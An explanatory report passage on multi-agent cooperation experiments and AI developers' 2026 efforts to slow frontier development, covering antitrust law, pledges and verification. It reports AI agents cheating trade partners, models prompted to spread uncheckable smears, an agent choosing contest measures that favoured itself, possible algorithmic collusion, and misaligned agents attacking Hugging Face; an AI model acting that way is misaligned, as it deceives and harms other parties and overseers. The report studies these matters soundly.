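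Later comparisons have changed the setting more than the models. Ng and Shen built a market of 18 agents based on DeepSeek-V3, which is older than most of *CoopEval*'s models. Each agent could produce one of three goods but benefited only from the other two, so it had to trade. It could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. All the agents could talk and remember how partners had treated them. During the 200-round run, they added 16 agents scripted to cheat, in three waves. The table shows the honest agents' average earnings over the whole run.

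| Mechanism | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator with escalating fines | 1,288 |
| Talk and memory only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court that charges a fee per complaint | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

The mediator performed best again, but contracts did slightly worse than no formal mechanism. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and they refused many or let them lapse. Agents breached 21% of the contracts that came due and paid the penalty. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, one vote settled the contract and the software then collected every payment. Repeated dealings, talk and memory also kept the market going without any formal mechanism, even when nearly half the participants were cheats.

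Ng and Shen attribute the poor result under punishment to agents leaving the punishing to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished, earnings should have stayed near 1,209. The punishments may have destroyed more earnings than they protected, since each point spent on punishing took 3 from the target. But each mechanism was run only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between them.

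Ng and Shen then replaced the scripted cheats with language models and tried six versions of the models' instructions. Under the most damaging version, the models mentioned real trades and added uncheckable claims about motives, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. This version cut honest agents' earnings by 13% but didn't stop the market. But an early version raised earnings by 14%, which suggests that effects of this size could be due to chance.

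The evidence on newer models comes from tests of single mechanisms. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol relied only on fully binding contracts. That fits the high scores for contracts in *CoopEval*, where agents couldn't back out of a contract after signing.

### What the experiments take for granted

*CoopEval* provided honest mediators, accurate histories and guaranteed payments at no charge to the agents. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that comparisons of mechanisms mostly leave out their costs. Even a small cost could change the ranking. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, agents averaged 1.83 points with a mediator and 1.77 with repetition, so a mediator's fee of more than about 0.06 points per agent per game would put mediation behind repetition.

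*CoopEval* also tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and Tewolde stresses that other versions could produce a different ranking. How the rules are chosen may matter too. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which competing agents agreed to settle a dispute by a performance tournament, and the winner had picked measures that favoured itself. *CoopEval*'s vote offers some protection against this, but a real group would first have to agree to hold one.

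Most such tests use small payoff tables or simple markets, where a contract can cover every possible move. Real contracts leave gaps. Ng and Shen cite a proof that, with such gaps, no mechanism can always lead selfish agents to the best joint outcome, though agents that give some weight to the group's welfare can come closer.

Unequal power is a further difficulty because the theorem covers only outcomes that every player prefers. In the board game that Wyse and colleagues used, contracts written as code raised the weaker player's score by 68% on boards where the stronger player could finish alone. The stronger player did not gain significantly, so it had little reason to sign. A developer with a long lead might likewise see little reason to sign a treaty.

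*CoopEval*'s games also left out anyone outside the group who could be harmed. In the traveller's dilemma, "cooperation" means that two sellers both charge the highest price, so a mechanism that raises the score there would help a cartel. Contracts and mediators were the best at keeping those prices high, and customers had no vote on them. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could serve collusion.

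## When AI developers tried to slow down together

Real AI developers face the same suspicion of collusion when they try to cooperate. In September 2026, leaders of four of the largest developers publicly supported slower development, and within a week some of their customers sued the companies over it. By early December, developers had signed voluntary safety pledges and taken some steps on their own, but had made no binding agreement to slow down together.

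### Which game the developers are in

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could lead AI companies to neglect safety even if all of them would be better off taking more care. They wrote that a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to cooperate, gains a lot if everyone does, loses little by cooperating alone, gains little by defecting alone, or would suffer badly if everyone defected.

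In the running example, where a developer either tests a new model or releases it at once, trust alone makes no difference, because each developer does better by releasing whatever the other does. The other four factors change the payoffs, and a large enough change produces a different game. In the table, each developer always gets 2 if both test, and a developer that tests alone always gets 0. The payoffs for releasing alone and for both releasing vary.

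| Payoff for releasing while the rival tests | Payoff if both release | Best choice | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Release, whatever the rival does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 1 | Test if the rival is at least 2/3 likely to test | Stag hunt |
| 3 | −1 | Do the opposite of the rival | Chicken |
| 1.5 | −1 | Test, whatever the rival does | No dilemma |

A developer that thinks racing puts it in enough danger will hold back without any institution. But rivals may judge the danger differently. If developer A has the payoffs of a stag hunt and developer B has those of a prisoner's dilemma, B will release whatever A does, and A, expecting this, will release too. A single developer that doubts the danger can therefore prevent a voluntary slowdown.

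Developers' statements are weak evidence of which game they are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes their situation as the classic prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's stated position sounds more like a stag hunt. In June 2026, it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A developer that hoped to race while the others paused could have written that too. The request for verification makes the statement a little more credible, because a developer that planned to cheat would prefer a pause that nobody checked. But such a developer could still safely ask for checks if nobody was likely to set them up.

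### Competing to be more careful

Competition might also make developers safer. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls this a race to the top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For example, when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

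In the running example, suppose a developer that takes more care than its rival wins recruits and customers worth *r*, and the rival loses the same amount. The careful developer then gets *r* instead of 0, and the careless one gets 3 − *r* instead of 3. These are the same payoffs as under a contract that makes a lone defector compensate its victim, but the developers don't need to sign one, because recruits and customers make the transfer by moving to the more careful developer. Taking care is therefore the dominant strategy when *r* is above 1.

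This only works for practices that outsiders can see and whose rewards outweigh what the developer gives up. Publishing a safety technique may well qualify. Giving up several months of a lead in AI probably hurts a developer far more than a few good recruits would help it, and outsiders can't easily see how fast a developer is moving in private. The evidence that the mechanism works at all is mostly Amodei's own account. He also acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead.

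By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought setting a good example was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still hoped to encourage a race to the top, but he also called for coordination across the industry and between governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial rivalry makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A joint slowdown tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, which benefits the leader, and Amodei wrote that coordination would allow time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

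### Statements, pledges and steps taken alone

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but according to Felstead, no developer paused. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones.

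In 2026, the calls came from inside the companies. The table shows the main events and separates what people said from what they did.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic says it would expect to pause if others verifiably did | Conditional statement |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Public statement |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace and commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators | Public statement and unilateral step |
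| 12 September | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis express support | Public statements |
| 18 September | Subscribers sue Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google | Legal challenge |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary pledge |
| 9 November | Companies and countries sign the Paris Call | Voluntary pledge |
| 30 November | Amodei outlines legislation and describes delays at Anthropic | Proposal and unilateral steps |

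Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed the July statement within about a day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but it didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

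Amodei's September essay went further and said that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Under his proposal, training would continue, but developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman of OpenAI, Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

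President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on 29 September he signed an accord with six AI companies at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), dismissed the accord, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, 2026, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*).

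The Paris Call was also voluntary. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

The unilateral steps are better evidence about incentives, because the developers gave something up to take them. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In November, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. It also delayed an early stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

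So a leading developer can slow down a little without any agreement. But Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days required by law, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted alone. The difference may reflect how much longer Anthropic thinks it could wait if its rivals had to wait too, though a company may also ask for more than it expects to get. Investors don't seem to have expected the voluntary steps to cost Anthropic much. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

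### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

A developer in the United States can compete with its rivals, or slow down on its own, without permission from them or a court. If it agrees with its rivals to slow down, however, it may break section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause the same way.

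Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient towards AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company that loses an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage it caused, so even if it sees only a one-in-three chance of losing, the amount it can expect to pay on average equals the full damage.

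The design of a pause affects the legal risk. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Everyone would resume once they had dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

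Felstead compares several versions of this scheme. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but developers have little reason to trust that the others will pause. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work. Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties all make a pause more likely to hold, but they help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

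Sellers whose pricing algorithms keep prices high without an agreement may escape antitrust liability, while developers who write down rules for a pause provide evidence against themselves. Antitrust law is therefore stronger against cooperation that needs an agreement than against cooperation that doesn't.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

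The outcome will depend largely on whether a court treats the public statements as an agreement. Three executives who praise a rival's essay have not obviously promised each other anything. The companies had not responded when Huamani reported on the suit a day after it was filed, and it is unclear how far the case has progressed since. But whatever the outcome, the case has already shown that talking about a joint slowdown can bring a developer legal costs.

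### Ways to make a slowdown lawful

Amodei suggested that the government could issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work. Other proposals use existing laws and agencies. The table draws on Felstead's article on joint pauses and an earlier one, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026).

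| Route | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Explain which safety work the Justice Department and the FTC consider acceptable | States and customers could still sue |
| Business review letter | Give the Justice Department's view of one specific plan | Each plan needs its own request, and others could still sue |
| Research-venture law | Guarantee the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual harm | Excludes limits on output unless Congress changes it |
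| Narrow exemption | Protect defined kinds of safety cooperation from antitrust claims | Needs Congress, and might shelter collusion |
| Legal duty to stop | Require developers to halt at set danger thresholds | Needs Congress, and somebody has to set the thresholds |

In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them, and several respondents have asked for protection for joint safety work. New guidance would probably help developers most with exchanging test methods or incident reports. It would help less with a slowdown, because it wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one subscribers filed in September.

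The research-venture law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, has a similar gap because it covers joint experiments but not limits on output. Felstead suggests Congress could extend it to limits demonstrably linked to a specific danger, under a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. He cites, as an example of an exemption, a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A legal duty to stop would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

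Many antitrust specialists think an exemption is unnecessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes leave developers more room than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of experts, whose most common answer was that no exemption is needed but guidance would help. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the Professional Engineers ruling may bar agencies and courts from trading off competition against safety at all, so the disagreement is partly about what existing law allows.

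Others suspect the companies' motives. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time. His concern was that the regulations could keep newcomers out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction from the administration to companies that had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

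The contest model gives this suspicion some support, because rivals that all halve their effort earn more even if the slower pace makes nobody safer. Developers could therefore want a joint slowdown purely for profit, so their support doesn't prove that it would benefit anyone else. The danger could still be real even if they would profit from slowing down.

An exemption alone wouldn't keep newcomers out, since they could catch up more easily if only the leading developers slowed down. Ferguson objects to combining an exemption with regulations that newcomers must also meet. But a slowdown might not make AI much safer if newcomers were free to race, so the rules that would make the slowdown effective could also protect the incumbents. Congress could reduce this conflict by applying the rules only to models above a certain level of capability and having someone other than the incumbents set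 that level.

Amodei's outline of 30 November relies more on legislation than on agreements between companies. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how quickly AI can be used to improve AI, and control over how fast frontier AI advances. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI before it as of 4 December, and none had become law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

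The government has already held back individual developers. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model because of officials' concerns. These measures restricted access to finished models, so they don't show that the government could control the pace of training.

The legal position also makes the events of 2026 hard to interpret. Developers may have failed to agree on a slowdown because each preferred to race, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or because their lawyers warned them not to. An institution that protects competition was in force throughout, so we can't infer from these events whether American developers would have cooperated without it.

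### What rivals can check

A lawful agreement to pause would still need a way to start the pause and a way to verify it. If two developers each promise to pause once the other verifiably has, they can keep their promises either by pausing together or by both carrying on. Anthropic has acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. A regulator or a common auditor could signal when to pause, so that neither developer has to stop first.

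Rivals can see each other's released models, prices and published test results, but normally not their unreleased models, training runs or how much of the research AI is doing. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to Nolan. Axios reports that Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Rivals learned about the prototype because something went wrong, and about Claude's share of the code because Anthropic chose to publish it. Developers trying to monitor a slowdown couldn't rely on either happening.

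Amodei's remedy is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. Delayed detection makes cheating worthwhile in repeated games, and if evaluators noticed a secret training run within weeks, they would remove much of that delay.

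The evaluators don't have to be perfect if the game is a stag hunt. In the version above, A will test if it is at least 2/3 confident that B will. Suppose evaluators at B correctly confirm a real slowdown 95% of the time. If A starts out 50% confident, their confirmation is enough for A as long as they wrongly confirm a fake slowdown no more than about 47% of the time. If A starts out 20% confident, that limit falls to about 12%. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even perfect evaluators wouldn't help unless someone punished the fake slowdowns they found.

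Anthropic's unilateral step also lets evaluators reassure OpenAI about Anthropic without giving Anthropic any information about OpenAI. Even then, the evaluators can reassure rivals only if they are allowed to publish their findings, or at least report them to someone the rivals trust. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can presumably also ask them to leave, perhaps just when a new model gives it a reason to cheat. This may be why Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators too. He writes that the White House accord recommends similar steps, but a company could later decide not to follow a recommendation.

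### Developers outside the agreements

Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause include participation by developers in several countries. American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Axios reports that openly available Chinese models are closing the gap. None of the six companies at the White House was Chinese. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call.

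A group of developers can slow down alone only for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and halve their pace, while developers elsewhere continue at the Americans' original pace. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. It would last longer if the developers behind depended on copying the leaders, since they would then slow down too, and it would run out sooner if researchers moved to companies that were still racing.

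Outsiders could overtake the members of an agreement to slow down, so including the strongest outsiders matters more than signing up many countries. An agreement among ten countries with no frontier AI developers would do little to slow the race.

Amodei's plan begins with democratic countries and seeks agreement with authoritarian ones later. Until then, he wants the United States to keep restricting exports to China. In Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's terms, this reduces the loss from cooperating when a rival doesn't, because a rival with fewer chips takes longer to catch up. It may also reduce trust, the first factor on their list, since China has reason to see the restrictions as an attempt to stay ahead rather than to improve safety.

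The AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that beginning with domestic regulation may be good, although its earlier plan put international coordination first. A domestic law could bind every developer in the country, including newcomers, without requiring them to agree among themselves. It would also give other governments something to observe before they committed. But it would use up some of the American lead, and a country that did not see AI as dangerous could take advantage of the delay.

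An agreement between governments would have to be verified inside companies that neither side controls, and neither country's antitrust authorities or courts could enforce it abroad. A foreign developer might suspect evaluators who have the same access as employees of spying. Tracking AI chips and checking what they are used for would be less intrusive, but might miss progress that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. Amodei notes that the White House has so far taken steps to set up a hotline with China so that each country can warn the other about AI incidents. The hotline wouldn't commit either country to slowing down.
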